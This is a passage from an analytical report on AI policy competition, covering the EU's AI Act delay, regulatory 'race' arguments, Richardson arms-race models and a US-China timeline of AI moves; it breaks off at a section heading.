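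The Commission expected its proposal to save between €297 million and €433 million in administrative costs, less than €1 per EU resident, which seems small beside such worries. It published no impact assessment because it considered the changes technical and saw no policy options worth comparing. As a result, there was no official estimate of whether the delay would help European companies catch up.

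### Whether the United States forced the delay

The US government tried to weaken EU digital rules. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance criticised European AI regulation at the Paris summit, and President Trump repeatedly threatened tariffs on countries whose rules he considered unfair to American technology companies. Nolan reports that a senior EU official told the *Financial Times* in November that Brussels had been "engaging" with the Trump administration over changes to the AI Act. TechRepublic's *EU Considers Delaying Key AI Act Rules* reports that the Commission confirmed it was in "constant contacts" with Washington but insisted on its right to make its own laws.

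On 24 November, five days after the Commission proposed the delay, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explicitly offered the EU "a cool steel and aluminum deal" if it rolled back its technology rules, as reported in Bloomberg's *Lutnick Says EU Must Ease Tech Rules for Lower Steel Tariffs* (2025). The United States was charging a 50 percent tariff on European steel and aluminium at the time. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Lutnick meets with EU Leaders in Brussels* makes the same link in official language. Offering a trade deal as a reward for changing regulation is a form of coercion.

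But an attempt at coercion may fail. The EU's competition chief, Teresa Ribera, replied that its digital rulebook was "not up for negotiation", according to Bloomberg's *EU Rejects US Demand to Ease Tech Rules for Lower Steel Tariffs* (2025). The demand also did not closely match the delay. In Corlin (2025), *US to cut steel tariffs only if EU agrees to soften digital rules enforcement*, American officials complain mainly about the treatment of big technology companies, and the EU defends two laws other than the AI Act, on digital markets and online platforms. The Omnibus on AI repealed neither law, and it left in place the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which apply to most of the leading American AI companies.

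Canada is an example of successful coercion. On 27 June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks over Canada's digital services tax, and two days later the Canadian government said it would repeal the tax. The EU took much longer to act and did something different from what the Americans had asked for. In September, after months of American pressure, a Commission official still said the coming package would not completely overhaul the Act (Euronews, 2025).

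The Commission used the proposal in its diplomacy. PYMNTS reports that the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, described the new package to Lutnick and his colleague Jamieson Greer at their meeting. Someone in Brussels had almost certainly considered how Washington would react. The law has no recital admitting that the EU gave in to a tariff threat, but this proves little, because no legislature is likely to write one.

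Late standards are the best-supported cause of the delay. The Commission, Parliament and the final law all cite them, and they created a real problem for companies. Worry about competitiveness best explains why the EU went further and loosened some rules permanently. American pressure may have made both decisions easier, but Poland, the Czech Republic and Airbus were asking for a delay anyway. Parliament approved the changes in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026). That margin suggests the delay had plenty of support inside Europe.

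### "Mutually Assured Deregulation"

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues that regulatory competition now dominates AI policy. Behind it is what Abiri calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the idea that governments should give up safety rules until they win the AI race and then deal with the risks. American politicians and companies cite China to make this argument, and Abiri finds a narrower version of it in Beijing.

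Abiri argues that sacrificing regulation for speed makes sense only if three claims are true, and rejects all three. The claims are that a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, that regulation slows development enough to matter, and that getting ahead improves security more than the lack of rules harms it.

The evidence on whether leads in AI last comes mainly from comparisons of American and Chinese models. On Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. The gaps narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power as China and nearly 12 times as much private investment.

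These numbers probably understate the gap between the two countries. The best models already answered about 90 percent of MMLU questions correctly, which left little room for scores to differ. A lead of a few months could also become more valuable if AI speeds up AI research, because the leader could use its models to pull further ahead. Abiri accepts that a short lead might be worth having if it brought decisive security benefits, but argues that the dangers of deploying AI without safeguards outweigh those benefits.

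The evidence suggests that rules need not harm companies much, but it doesn't support Abiri's stronger claim that they quite often speed up innovation. Much of the research concerns environmental regulation, and one review that Abiri cites found generally small effects on competitiveness. The AI Act's estimated costs are also consistent with limited harm.

Abiri's title implies a trap in which each country loosens its rules because the other might. Suppose two countries start with strict rules. A country that loosens alone takes 3 points of advantage from its rival, suffers 2 points of harm from accidents at home, and causes 2 points of harm abroad. It ends up 1 point better off, and its rival 5 points worse off. If the rival then loosens too, the advantages cancel out and each is 4 points worse off than at the start. Neither wants to go back to strict rules alone, because it would then be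 5 points worse off instead of 4. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the countries would need an agreement to escape it.

If the advantage is only 1 point, the trap disappears. A country that loosens alone ends up 1 point worse off. If its rival has already loosened, it does better by staying strict (minus 3) than by following (minus 4). Abiri's claims that leads are short and regulation is a small burden imply a small advantage, as in this second case. If those claims are right, governments that loosen their rules are making a mistake that any of them could correct without waiting for the others.

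The timing of policy changes shows little mutual deregulation between the United States and China, which moved in opposite directions in both 2023 and 2025. China relaxed its draft rules on generative AI in July 2023, when the American government was moving towards more regulation. President Biden signed an executive order with new safety requirements that October. Trump revoked it in January 2025, and in March China published new rules on labelling AI-generated content.

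Racing can also lead a government to intervene more. *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, argues that Washington has moved towards directing the whole AI industry, from chips to applications, in the name of beating China. Amazon and Microsoft, which have an interest in how governments regulate AI, supported the project. Still, CERRE's description fits export controls and state-backed investment better than "deregulation" does.

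### China's binding rules

China regulated several kinds of AI before the EU did. Its rules for recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022 and let users turn recommendations off. Rules for deepfakes followed in January 2023, for generative AI services in August 2023, and for labels on AI-generated content in September 2025. Neither theory predicts this well. China could not have copied an AI Act that was still a draft, and a government that thought every rule would make it fall behind would not have adopted four sets of them.

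Siegmann and Anderljung thought China was more likely than the United States to copy the EU, because it had already copied EU laws on competition, chemicals and data protection, but they noted that China's early start on AI made this less likely. They suggested that a 2018 California law requiring some bots to identify themselves might have inspired the labelling rules, but they found no evidence of a link.

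China's treatment of generative AI shows which rules competition can weaken. The April 2023 draft rules would have required companies to ensure that their models' output was true and accurate, which no developer could have guaranteed. Abiri reports that the final version dropped this requirement, along with a blanket licensing requirement. The government kept security assessments, registration of algorithms and the duty to follow "core socialist values". It also exempted research and products not offered to the Chinese public, so a company could develop a model freely but had to satisfy the censors before releasing it to that public.

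The Chinese government apparently dropped requirements that would have slowed development and kept those that protect its control over information. It also postponed a general AI law that had been on its legislative agenda in 2023 and 2024. Concern about falling behind may plausibly explain both choices, but Chinese officials do not publish their deliberations. Abiri acknowledges that scholars have to infer their motives from public statements and successive drafts.

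### Frontier-AI laws in American states

In the United States, AI rules spread between states while the federal government tried to stop them. California passed SB 53 in September 2025, New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, and Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026. All three apply to developers of the most advanced models. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) describes them as apparently coordinated, with shared definitions and core obligations. California's law focuses on transparency, New York's adds an oversight office, and Illinois's requires independent audits of companies' safety practices.

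The evidence of influence is much stronger here than for national strategies. New York's legislature had passed a somewhat different bill, and Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it closer to California's law, SB 53. She said it built on California's framework. New York could not have learned from SB 53's results, because the law had not yet taken effect. More likely, New York wanted the two laws to be compatible. A company that has already published a safety plan for California can use most of it in New York, so shared definitions create little extra work for the company and give it less reason to object.

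This is similar to the process Siegmann and Anderljung described for the EU, but with California as the source. They expected that rules might reach the federal government through the states, and in June 2026 two members of Congress, one from each party, released a draft based on the three states' approach. The GW Regulatory Studies Center says the draft also resembles the AI Act, since both define the products they cover, require safety checks and make companies report serious incidents, but many product-safety laws do the same. Leading AI companies had also promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, so American and European legislators may have drawn on the same company practices.

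The federal government opposed the state laws, citing American leadership in AI as one reason. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI regulation from a large budget bill. In December Trump threatened, in an executive order, to withhold federal money from states whose AI laws conflicted with national policy. New York's governor still signed the RAISE Act later that month.

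According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center, the executive order got Colorado, Utah and Texas to repeal or narrow some of their rules. But some of the retreat came months before the order. Texas legislators cut down their main AI bill in the spring of 2025, and Colorado postponed its law that August. A president who threatens to withhold funds also has less power over state laws than a legislature that can forbid them, as some American states did when they barred their cities from passing smoking laws. The congressional draft would go further than the order by overriding other state laws and making much of the three states' approach national.

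## Action-reaction models of arms races

A government may respond to a rival only once, and even two governments that keep responding to each other may reach stable levels of arms. The British physicist Lewis Fry Richardson worked out the conditions under which this happens. Most statistical research on arms races still starts from the model in his book *Arms and Insecurity*, published posthumously in 1960.

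### Richardson's equations

Let x be one country's level of armaments and y its rival's. In Richardson's model they change like this:

dx/dt = ky - ax + g

dy/dt = lx - by + h

Here dx/dt is how fast the first country's armaments are rising, in units per year, and three things determine it:

- ky is the reaction to the rival. The first country adds k units a year for every unit the rival has.
- -ax is the drag of cost, which Richardson called fatigue. The more arms a country has, the more it pays to maintain them and the harder its taxpayers and finance ministry resist buying more.
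- g covers motives that do not depend on the rival's arms, such as an old grievance, a wish for prestige or a powerful domestic arms industry.

The letters l, b and h have the same meanings for the second country.

Armaments stop changing when both rates are zero, so that ax = ky + g and by = lx + h. Solving the two equations together gives

x = (bg + kh) / (ab - kl)

y = (ah + lg) / (ab - kl)

The outcome depends on whether ab is larger than kl. Suppose the rival permanently adds one unit. The first country then adds k/a units, the point at which the extra drag cancels the extra reaction. The rival responds to each of those with l/b units of its own, or kl/ab units in total. If ab exceeds kl, that total is less than one, so each round is smaller than the last and both countries settle at the levels above. If kl exceeds ab, and g and h are positive, both countries keep building up, and the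 formulas no longer give levels at which they would settle.

The table shows four cases. In all of them a and b are 0.4, and g and h are 10.

| k | l | x settles at | y settles at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | About 82 | About 45 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Never | Never |

When k and l are both 0.2, each country ends up with twice the armaments it would have had if it had ignored the other, and neither has gained on its rival. This is an expensive race, but not an escalating one. The countries' reactions to each other also magnify other changes. If a new government in the first country raises g from 10 to 11, the two countries' combined armaments go up by 5 units, compared with 2.5 if neither reacted to the other.

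In the third case the first country reacts as strongly as in the runaway case, but its rival hardly reacts at all, and both level off. With l at 0.1, the race would escalate only if k were above 1.6. If l is zero, the race cannot escalate at any value of k. With k at 0.5, for example, the first country stops at about 56 while its rival stays at 25. One frightened government can therefore waste a lot of money, but the race escalates only if both governments react to each other.

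These cases are hard to distinguish with only a few years of data. Suppose both countries are at 25 and suddenly begin to react to each other. If k and l are 0.2, each adds 4.5 units in the first year, 3.7 in the second and 3.0 in the third. If k and l are 0.5, each adds 13.1, then 14.5, then 16.1. Armaments jump in the first year in both cases, by 18 percent and 53 percent respectively. Yearly additions that keep growing are the sign of an escalating race, but noisy budgets can hide that growth for a long time.

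No country can arm without limit. Eventually it runs out of money, signs a treaty, goes to war or changes its mind, and any of these changes the model's coefficients. The governments in Richardson's model also react mechanically to the rival's current arms, without considering what the rival will do next.

### Tests on the superpowers

Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary, gave the action-reaction idea its best-known form in a 1967 speech. He said that a nuclear build-up by either superpower would "necessarily trigger reactions on the other side", as quoted by the nuclear policy blog Arms Control Wonk (2014).

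Researchers usually test such a claim with a yearly version of Richardson's equations, which *Determining Military Expenditures* (Dunne, Perlo-Freeman and Smith, 2008) sets out before reviewing the results. The change in a country's spending this year depends on a constant, its rival's spending and its own spending last year. For a Richardson race, the coefficient on the rival's spending should be positive for both countries, and the coefficient on a country's own past spending should be negative because of the drag.

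Even for the Cold War, which should be the easiest case, Dunne and colleagues report that the evidence is ambiguous and depends heavily on how the researcher specifies the model. A project description on the grant database Grantome also notes, as a somewhat surprising result, that statistical tests had found little hard evidence that the superpowers reacted to each other.

One possible explanation is that each country reacted to the other in advance. If American officials expect the Soviet Union to buy more missiles next year, they may fund a response in this year's budget. When they guess correctly, the American increase comes first, and a regression testing for a delayed American response won't detect one. McGinnis and Williams (1989), in *Change and Stability in Superpower Rivalry*, tested this idea with a vector autoregression, a model that predicts each of several quantities from the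 past values of all of them. Their data covered American and Soviet military spending, diplomatic hostility between the two countries and American national output. They concluded that the two governments behaved roughly like rational states that anticipated each other, and that this linked their policies in a single system.

This is a reasonable account of how defence ministries work, but it makes the action-reaction theory hard to refute. We should see little delayed reaction whether governments anticipate each other well or ignore each other. To tell these cases apart, we would need to find a surprise, such as a Soviet programme that American intelligence had missed, and check whether the American budget changed once officials found out.

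Spending may also be the wrong quantity to test. A general deciding how many missiles to ask for probably cares about how many the other side has, not what they cost. And officials can react only to what they believe at the time. In 1976 the CIA roughly doubled its estimate of the share of Soviet output that went to defence. A researcher who uses the revised figures for the early 1970s is testing whether Americans reacted to numbers they had not yet seen.

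### India and Pakistan, Greece and Turkey

India and Pakistan are one of the few pairs for which researchers have consistently found a Richardson race, according to Dunne and colleagues. But they cite a 1994 analysis by Ido Oren in which the apparent race disappeared after he accounted for how hostile the two countries were to each other, as we would expect if bad relations push up both budgets at once. In Dunne and colleagues' own data for 1988 to 2003, which measure military spending as a share of GDP, India's response to its rivals' spending was positive but not statistically significant. Pakistan's was significant but negative, meaning its military share tended to fall when its rivals spent more. With at most 16 years of data per country, neither result deserves much confidence, but they look little like a Richardson race.

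Pakistan's economy is much smaller than India's, so it would struggle to match Indian spending, and it has other ways to respond. The Carnegie Endowment (2012), an American think tank, found that Pakistan was developing missiles to deter an Indian attack with conventional forces, while India was developing them mainly to strengthen its deterrent against China. It concluded that the two countries might both be racing, but that they were "running on different tracks and chasing vastly different goals". If so, India's y is partly a response to China, which Richardson's two equations leave out.

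Studies of Greece and Turkey have found influence in both directions, in one direction or in neither, depending on who ran the test and how. Dunne, Nikolaidou and Smith (2005), in *Is there an arms race between Greece and Turkey?*, found signs that the two countries' spending was cointegrated, which means that both series drift over time but do not drift apart permanently. But the relationship did not take the form Richardson's model requires.

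Two defence budgets can be cointegrated because of a common cause. Greece and Turkey both belong to NATO, and for years the US Congress gave them military aid in a fixed ratio of seven to ten. Such arrangements could keep their budgets in line even if neither government responded to the other. Cointegration is still better evidence than a simple correlation, because any two budgets that grow with their economies will be correlated, even if the countries have nothing to do with each other.

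Perhaps governments don't respond in proportion to their rivals' spending. *The Prisoner's Dilemma and Regime-Switching in the Greek-Turkish Arms Race* (Sola, Spagnolo and Smith, 2000) treats the rivalry as a repeated game in which each country chooses a high or low share of military spending. The four possible states are both high, both low, and either country high while the other is low. A country might ignore its rival's small increases for a decade and then switch to high spending after a crisis. A Richardson regression would average the decade and the switch into a single coefficient that doesn't describe either one accurately.

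Dunne and Smith (2007), in *The Econometrics of Military Arms Races*, reviewed this literature and concluded that the strength of the reaction between rivals is unlikely to stay constant over time, and that researchers cannot study two countries without considering the wider strategic setting. They add that researchers have concentrated on races in which both sides build up the same kind of force, because these are easier to estimate, and that unequal contests over different kinds of capability may be much more important. Competition in AI probably has more in common with these unequal contests.

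### What predicts military budgets better than a rival

Two countries observed over a few decades provide little data, so Dunne and colleagues pooled 136 countries from 1988 to 2003, using figures from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). They asked what explained changes in each country's military burden, the share of GDP it spends on its armed forces.

Rivals' military spending had a small and statistically insignificant effect. Taken at face value, if a country's rivals doubled their spending, its own military burden would rise by about half a percent, for example from 3 percent of GDP to 3.02 percent. The total spending of all the countries that affect its security, including friendly neighbours, mattered more. In a version of the test that left out most members of NATO and the old Warsaw Pact, doubling that total was associated with a rise from 3 percent to about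 3.26 percent. So a country's military spending seems to track its region's spending more closely than its rivals'. Dunne and colleagues suggest that governments may be keeping up with their neighbours' latest equipment, which would be emulation, or facing the same regional threats, which would be a common shock.

Domestic conditions had clearer effects. War raised the burden a good deal, and democracy lowered it. By their estimate, a country that moved from the least to the most democratic end of the standard 21-point scale would cut its burden by about 14 percent.

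The best predictor was the country's own budget the year before. When Dunne and colleagues added it to a simple pooled regression, the share of variation explained rose from 28 to 92 percent. In a version that compares each country only with itself over time, about 60 percent of a difference in one year's burden carried over to the next, and the effect of rivals was zero to two decimal places. Armies have salaries, pensions and ten-year contracts to pay for, so most of next year's budget is settled before governments consider what rivals are doing.

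This is weaker evidence against Richardson than it might seem, because his model also makes a country's spending depend on its own past. With a drag of 0.4, as in the worked examples, about 60 percent of last year's level carries over. And if a government doubled its army 20 years ago out of fear of a rival, the analysis will attribute the army's size today to past spending rather than to the rival. The near-zero effect of rivals is the result that counts against the action-reaction theory.

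Even that finding is not entirely secure. Two of the three researchers had found a strong and robust effect of rivals in an earlier study with different data. In the newer data, rivals had a significant effect among the 34 poorest countries. When the researchers estimated the response separately for each of the 35 countries with rivals, 20 responses were positive and 15 negative. Eight of the positive responses, including Turkey's and Ethiopia's, and five of the negative ones were statistically significant. An average close to zero can therefore hide some real races, so finding out whether two particular countries are racing requires studying those two.

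### The dispute over arms races and war

Much of the worry about arms races comes from the belief that they end in war. *Arms Races and Escalation* (Wallace, 1979) seemed to confirm this. Wallace took 99 serious disputes between major powers, calculated how fast each side's military spending had been growing beforehand, and multiplied the two growth rates. A high score was supposed to mean that both sides had been arming quickly. Disputes with high scores nearly always led to war, and the others hardly ever did.

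Critics attacked both the index and the list of disputes. Multiplying growth rates can make a one-sided build-up look like a race, since 30 percent growth on one side and 4 percent on the other scores higher than 10 percent on both. Wallace had also split the two world wars into many separate disputes between pairs of countries, so those wars supplied much of his evidence. In *Arms Races and Escalation*, Diehl (1983) adjusted the coding and the index and found no clear relationship between arms races and war. Only about a quarter of disputes that followed a mutual build-up led to war, and most wars broke out without one.

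Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, then tested the competing measures of an arms race on the competing sets of disputes. Arms races made war more likely in every combination, and removing the contested world war cases changed the results little. The table gives Wallace's result and one test from each of the other studies.

| | Disputes after an arms race that led to war | Other disputes that led to war |
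|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |

Diehl and Sample found fairly similar rates of war after an arms race, and their studies differ mainly in the number of cases. If arms races had no connection with war, a gap as large as Diehl's would still appear by chance about three times in ten, while one as large as Sample's would appear about three times in 10,000. Sample also found that many of the races that had apparently ended peacefully were followed by war between the same countries within five years.

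All three studies start with disputes, so they would miss any arms race that frightened both sides into avoiding disputes altogether. In *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005) instead identified arms races among strategic rivals from 1816 to 1993, whether or not a dispute followed. They found that races made both disputes and wars more likely, and found no sign that races deterred anyone. More recently, Benmelech and Monteiro estimated that even sharp increases in military spending bring only modest gains in deterrence.

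Whether arms races cause war remains an open question. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998) pointed out in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate* that the link could be direct, indirect or spurious. Countries that expect to fight each other will buy weapons and are also more likely to fight, so arms races could be a symptom of hostility. To address this, Gibler and colleagues used a statistical model that treats disputes and wars as separate stages, and they still found the association. But no model can fully measure how much two governments distrust each other. The safest reading is that a mutual build-up is a warning sign, though about three quarters of the disputes that follow one do not lead to war.

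### What to measure for AI

To apply Richardson's model to AI, we have to decide what x and y measure. They should measure something that a government can increase, that its rival can see, and that means much the same thing in both countries. None of the obvious candidates does well on all three.

Defence AI budgets are the closest equivalent to armaments, but much military AI is software inside a larger programme, such as a fighter jet's targeting system, and accountants don't list it separately. China publishes no comparable figure. Figures for public research spending are easier to find, and governments control that spending directly, but it also funds work that wouldn't threaten a rival, such as cancer screening.

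Advanced chips are a better measure in some ways, since they are physical objects and any serious AI effort needs them. However, private companies buy most of them. A country can also reduce its rival's supply through export controls, whereas in Richardson's model it can respond to its rival's arms only by building more of its own.

Private investment is by far the largest sum and also the most misleading. Richardson gave the drag term a minus sign because he treated armaments as a burden. Unlike a warship, a data centre can earn the money to build the next one. Suppose two countries ignore each other, and AI earns each of them enough to expand its spending by a tenth a year on top of the usual 10 units. Then dx/dt = 0.1x + 10, which is also the equation for the runaway race in the table, where reaction exceeds drag by 0.1. Starting from 25, each country's spending would rise to 38, 53 and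 then 69 over three years in either case, so spending alone would not show whether the countries were racing. To find out, one would have to wait until something unrelated, such as a banking crisis, cut one country's spending, and see whether the other slowed down too.

CEPA, a think tank in Washington, warns that there are so many statistics on AI, and so little agreement about which matter, that someone can support any story by choosing carefully. It prefers companies' revenue and market share. These are sensible measures of who is ahead commercially, but poor choices for x and y because no government can set them.

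Uncertainty about the rival's level is itself a danger. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that assessments of its capabilities are often badly wrong. Governments that are unsure tend to assume the worst, as Americans did in the late 1950s when they believed in a "missile gap" that in fact favoured the United States. In Richardson's model, suppose k and l are 0.2, so that both sides would settle at 50 if they saw each other's effort accurately. If each side instead thinks the other's effort is two and a half times its true level, each behaves as if its reaction coefficient were 0.5, and the race has no resting point. Better information could stop such a race even if neither side became less hostile.

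### Whether AI competition is an arms race

Paul Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) is the best-known argument that AI competition is not an arms race. Like many other scholars, he starts from the fact that AI is a general-purpose technology. It has military uses, but armed forces modernise all the time, and adopting a new technology is not in itself an arms race, even when they do it in response to a rival.

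He uses Wallace's definition of an arms race, which requires abnormally fast growth in the military spending of two or more countries at the same time, driven by their rivalry and not by domestic forces. The countries must also be roughly comparable in capability and closely interdependent in their foreign and defence policies. Military spending normally grew 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, but in an arms race it grew more than 10 percent, and sometimes as much as 20 to 25 percent.

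Scharre accepts that the United States and China arguably meet the conditions about capability and interdependence, but he thinks they fail the one about spending. Bloomberg Government estimated American defence spending on AI research and development at $5 billion in the 2020 fiscal year, about 0.7 percent of a defence budget of more than $700 billion.

That figure is less decisive than it looks because it shows the level of AI spending, while Wallace's test is about growth. AI spending could have been tiny and still doubled every year. If only the total defence budget counts, AI could hardly ever qualify. To raise the growth of a $700 billion budget from 4 percent to 10 percent by itself, AI spending would have had to jump from $5 billion to $47 billion in one year. Scharre's own classic example, the Anglo-German race before the First World War, was a race in warships, and people usually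 track it through naval budgets and battleship counts.

Total military spending since then has mostly been consistent with his view. SIPRI estimates that in 2024 it grew by 5.7 percent in the United States and 7.0 percent in China after inflation, faster than Wallace's norm but below his threshold for an arms race. In January 2026 President Trump called for a 2027 defence budget of $1.5 trillion, about 50 percent more than the year before. That increase would easily exceed the threshold, but Wallace's definition requires both sides to accelerate their spending together, and China's official defence budget had been growing at a steady rate of about 7 percent.

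The narrower category of autonomy and autonomous systems looks different. The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for it for the 2026 fiscal year. Compared with the $5 billion of 2020, that is growth of about 18 percent a year before adjusting for inflation, within Wallace's range for an arms race. But the two figures cover different things. Most of the $13.4 billion was for drones and other uncrewed vehicles, while the earlier figure covered only research and development. The $13.4 billion was also a request, not money spent. And without a matching Chinese series, American growth can't show that the two countries were reacting to each other.

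A more basic objection is that the definition is too narrow for this technology. Scharre argues that counting private investment would make the sums larger but weaken the case for calling it an "arms" race, since most of the money doesn't go to weapons. Rendall and colleagues nevertheless treat competition over advanced AI as a potential arms race. They think the first country to build AI far more capable than people might be able to dominate the others, or that others might fear it could. If so, a civilian laboratory training a general model could alarm a rival more than a new tank would, and a definition limited to defence budgets would leave out most of what the two sides watch.

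They have a point about what to count. But counting all AI investment includes a lot of spending that has nothing to do with any rival, as the example of the profitable data centres shows. A wider measure therefore requires stronger evidence that the spending is a reaction to a rival.

A growth threshold also misses rivalry that keeps spending high without increasing it further, whichever spending it covers. In Richardson's second case, where both countries settle at 50, growth eventually falls to zero, though each country still spends twice what it would without the other. Wallace's test would detect an arms race only in the first two years, when spending was growing by more than 10 percent.

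Scharre sees dangers in military competition in AI, which he prefers to call a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less secure. He also allows that it could resemble an arms race in the biologist's sense, where predator and prey keep adapting to each other and neither gains. For example, if one army lets machines make decisions faster than people can, its opponents may feel forced to do the same, until commanders on both sides have less control over the fighting than they want. This kind of race may not show up in budgets, because taking a human out of a decision costs very little. In Richardson's terms, the drag would be small, so even weak reactions could escalate without limit.

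Armed forces could also compete by testing less. Scharre illustrates the danger with the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Under pressure to keep to schedule, the programme carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow problem. In April 2000 that problem caused a crash that killed 19 people. The programme's manager attributed the hurry to a funding deadline.

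## The United States and China: who reacted to whom

Most claims about an AI race concern the United States and China. Ten years of data on two countries is too little for a useful regression, so the next best method is to go through the main moves in order and ask whether each was a reaction to the other country.

Four questions help determine whether one country's move was a reaction to the other's. The first is whether the text names the rival. This is weak evidence either way, since officials may stay silent out of tact. The second is whether the government had planned the move before the rival acted. If so, the rival may have changed the move's content or timing but did not cause it. The third is whether the response is of the same kind, as in Richardson's model, where countries answer arms with arms. The fourth is whether a common shock would explain the move. The table applies these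 questions to the main moves after the first American reports on AI, in October 2016.

| Move | Supposed reaction to | Names the rival? | Planned earlier? | Same kind? | Common shock? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2017: China's AI plan | 2016 US reports | No | Partly | Yes | AlphaGo |
| February 2019: American AI Initiative | China's 2017 plan | No | Partly | Partly | Many countries were writing strategies |
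| March 2021: US National Security Commission report | China's AI plans | Yes | Congress ordered it in 2018 | Partly | Unlikely |
| October 2022: US chip controls | China's military use of AI | Yes | Built on earlier limits on Huawei | No | No |
| December 2024: Chinese ban on mineral exports | New US chip controls a day earlier | Yes | Prepared in advance | Yes | No |
| July 2025: US AI Action Plan | DeepSeek R1 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Possible |
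| July 2025: China's Global AI Governance Action Plan | US AI Action Plan | No | Yes | No | Unnecessary, as the dates were fixed |
| August 2025: AI Plus guidelines | US AI Action Plan | No | Yes | No | Possible |
| March 2026: chip measures in China's 15th Five-Year Plan | US chip controls | No | Partly | No | Unlikely |
| November 2026: US rule on remote use of chips | Chinese companies renting chips abroad | Yes | Yes | No | No |

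### From AlphaGo to the chip controls

One of the 2016 American reports included a chart showing that China had overtaken the United States in papers on deep learning, the technique behind most recent progress in AI. China's cabinet, the State Council, published the New Generation AI Development Plan nine months later. But the Chinese government had already made AI a priority in its Internet Plus strategy of July 2015 and published a three-year AI plan in May 2016, before any of the American reports.

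A more likely cause is AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. Two professors who had advised the Chinese government told *The New York Times* in 2017 that the match was a sort of Sputnik moment. AlphaGo's win was a shock common to most countries, but in Beijing it was also news about American technology, because Google owned the London company that built the program. The 2017 plan calls AI "a new focus of international competition" without naming the United States. American progress probably influenced the plan, but more through a company's achievement than through anything the US government had published.

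Americans then routinely cited the goal in China's plan of leading the world by 2030 as a reason to do more. Lin (2026), in *Forged in a Knife Fight*, writes that it comes up in practically every congressional briefing on the subject. Even so, President Trump's first response was modest. His February 2019 executive order, the American AI Initiative, directed agencies to prioritize AI within their existing budgets. It mentioned "strategic competitors" but not China. Britain, France and Germany had also published strategies by then, so the United States might well have issued something similar without a Chinese plan.

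The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up in 2018, was much more explicit. In its final report of March 2021, it warned that China could overtake the United States within a decade. It recommended raising non-defence AI research spending to $32 billion a year by 2026 and keeping China at least two generations behind in chips. By 2025 research spending was a small fraction of that target, but the government had gone further on chips than the commission recommended. In Richardson's terms, the United States responded more by trying to hold down China's y than by raising its own x.

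The clearest case of the American government reacting to China over AI is the export controls of 7 October 2022. The Commerce Department began requiring licences, which it would normally refuse, to sell China the most advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. It said that the Chinese military was using such chips to develop weapons and make decisions faster. Three weeks earlier the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had said that it was no longer enough for the United States to stay a couple of generations ahead. The controls came almost eight weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so they were not a reaction to it.

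### Two plans in three days

On 23 July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, which called for winning the AI race and countering Chinese influence in international bodies. On 26 July the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, presented a Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai, which called for cooperation through the United Nations. The Chinese plan can easily be read as a rebuttal of the American one.

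Both dates, however, had been set in advance. Trump had signed an order on 23 January giving his advisers 180 days to write the American plan, so it was due on 22 July. Li spoke at the opening of the World AI Conference, an annual event whose date was already fixed. The Chinese government had issued a declaration on AI governance at the 2024 conference, and its 2025 plan developed ideas that Xi Jinping had announced in October 2023. The two documents would have appeared three days apart even if no one in Beijing had read the American one, so the gap is not evidence for or against influence.

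The timing of Xi's 2023 announcement was a similar coincidence. He made it on 18 October, the day after the United States tightened its chip controls, but the summit where he spoke, on China's Belt and Road overseas infrastructure programme, had been planned for months.

This doesn't rule out influence on the wording. Li warned in Shanghai that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies, and a speechwriter could easily have added that line in three days. An earlier draft of the speech would show whether that happened. A thirteen-point plan that several ministries had to approve is much harder to rewrite that quickly.

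DeepSeek's R1 model probably did not cause the American plan, although the plan also looks like a reaction to it. R1 came out on 20 January 2025, and within days the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer told the Senate that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment", according to *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026). But Trump ordered the plan on 23 January, four days before Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent and most American politicians took notice.

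China's open models may have influenced the content of the American plan. The plan encourages American companies to release open models, partly because such models could become the standard in other countries. Chan's testimony to Congress, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026), praised the plan for recognising that a shortage of good American open models leaves this market to China. The Energy Department has since started its own open-model programme. China has influenced the United States here, but only on a small scale, and the leading American companies still keep most of their best models closed.

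A month after the Shanghai conference, the State Council published its AI Plus guidelines, which aim to get AI into factories, hospitals, schools and government offices. They set a target of 70 percent take-up for smart devices and AI agents by 2027. Of all the Chinese moves in 2025, this is the hardest to explain as a reaction to Washington, because Li had announced AI Plus in March 2024, during the Biden administration, and its name and approach came from Internet Plus.

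### How China responded to the controls

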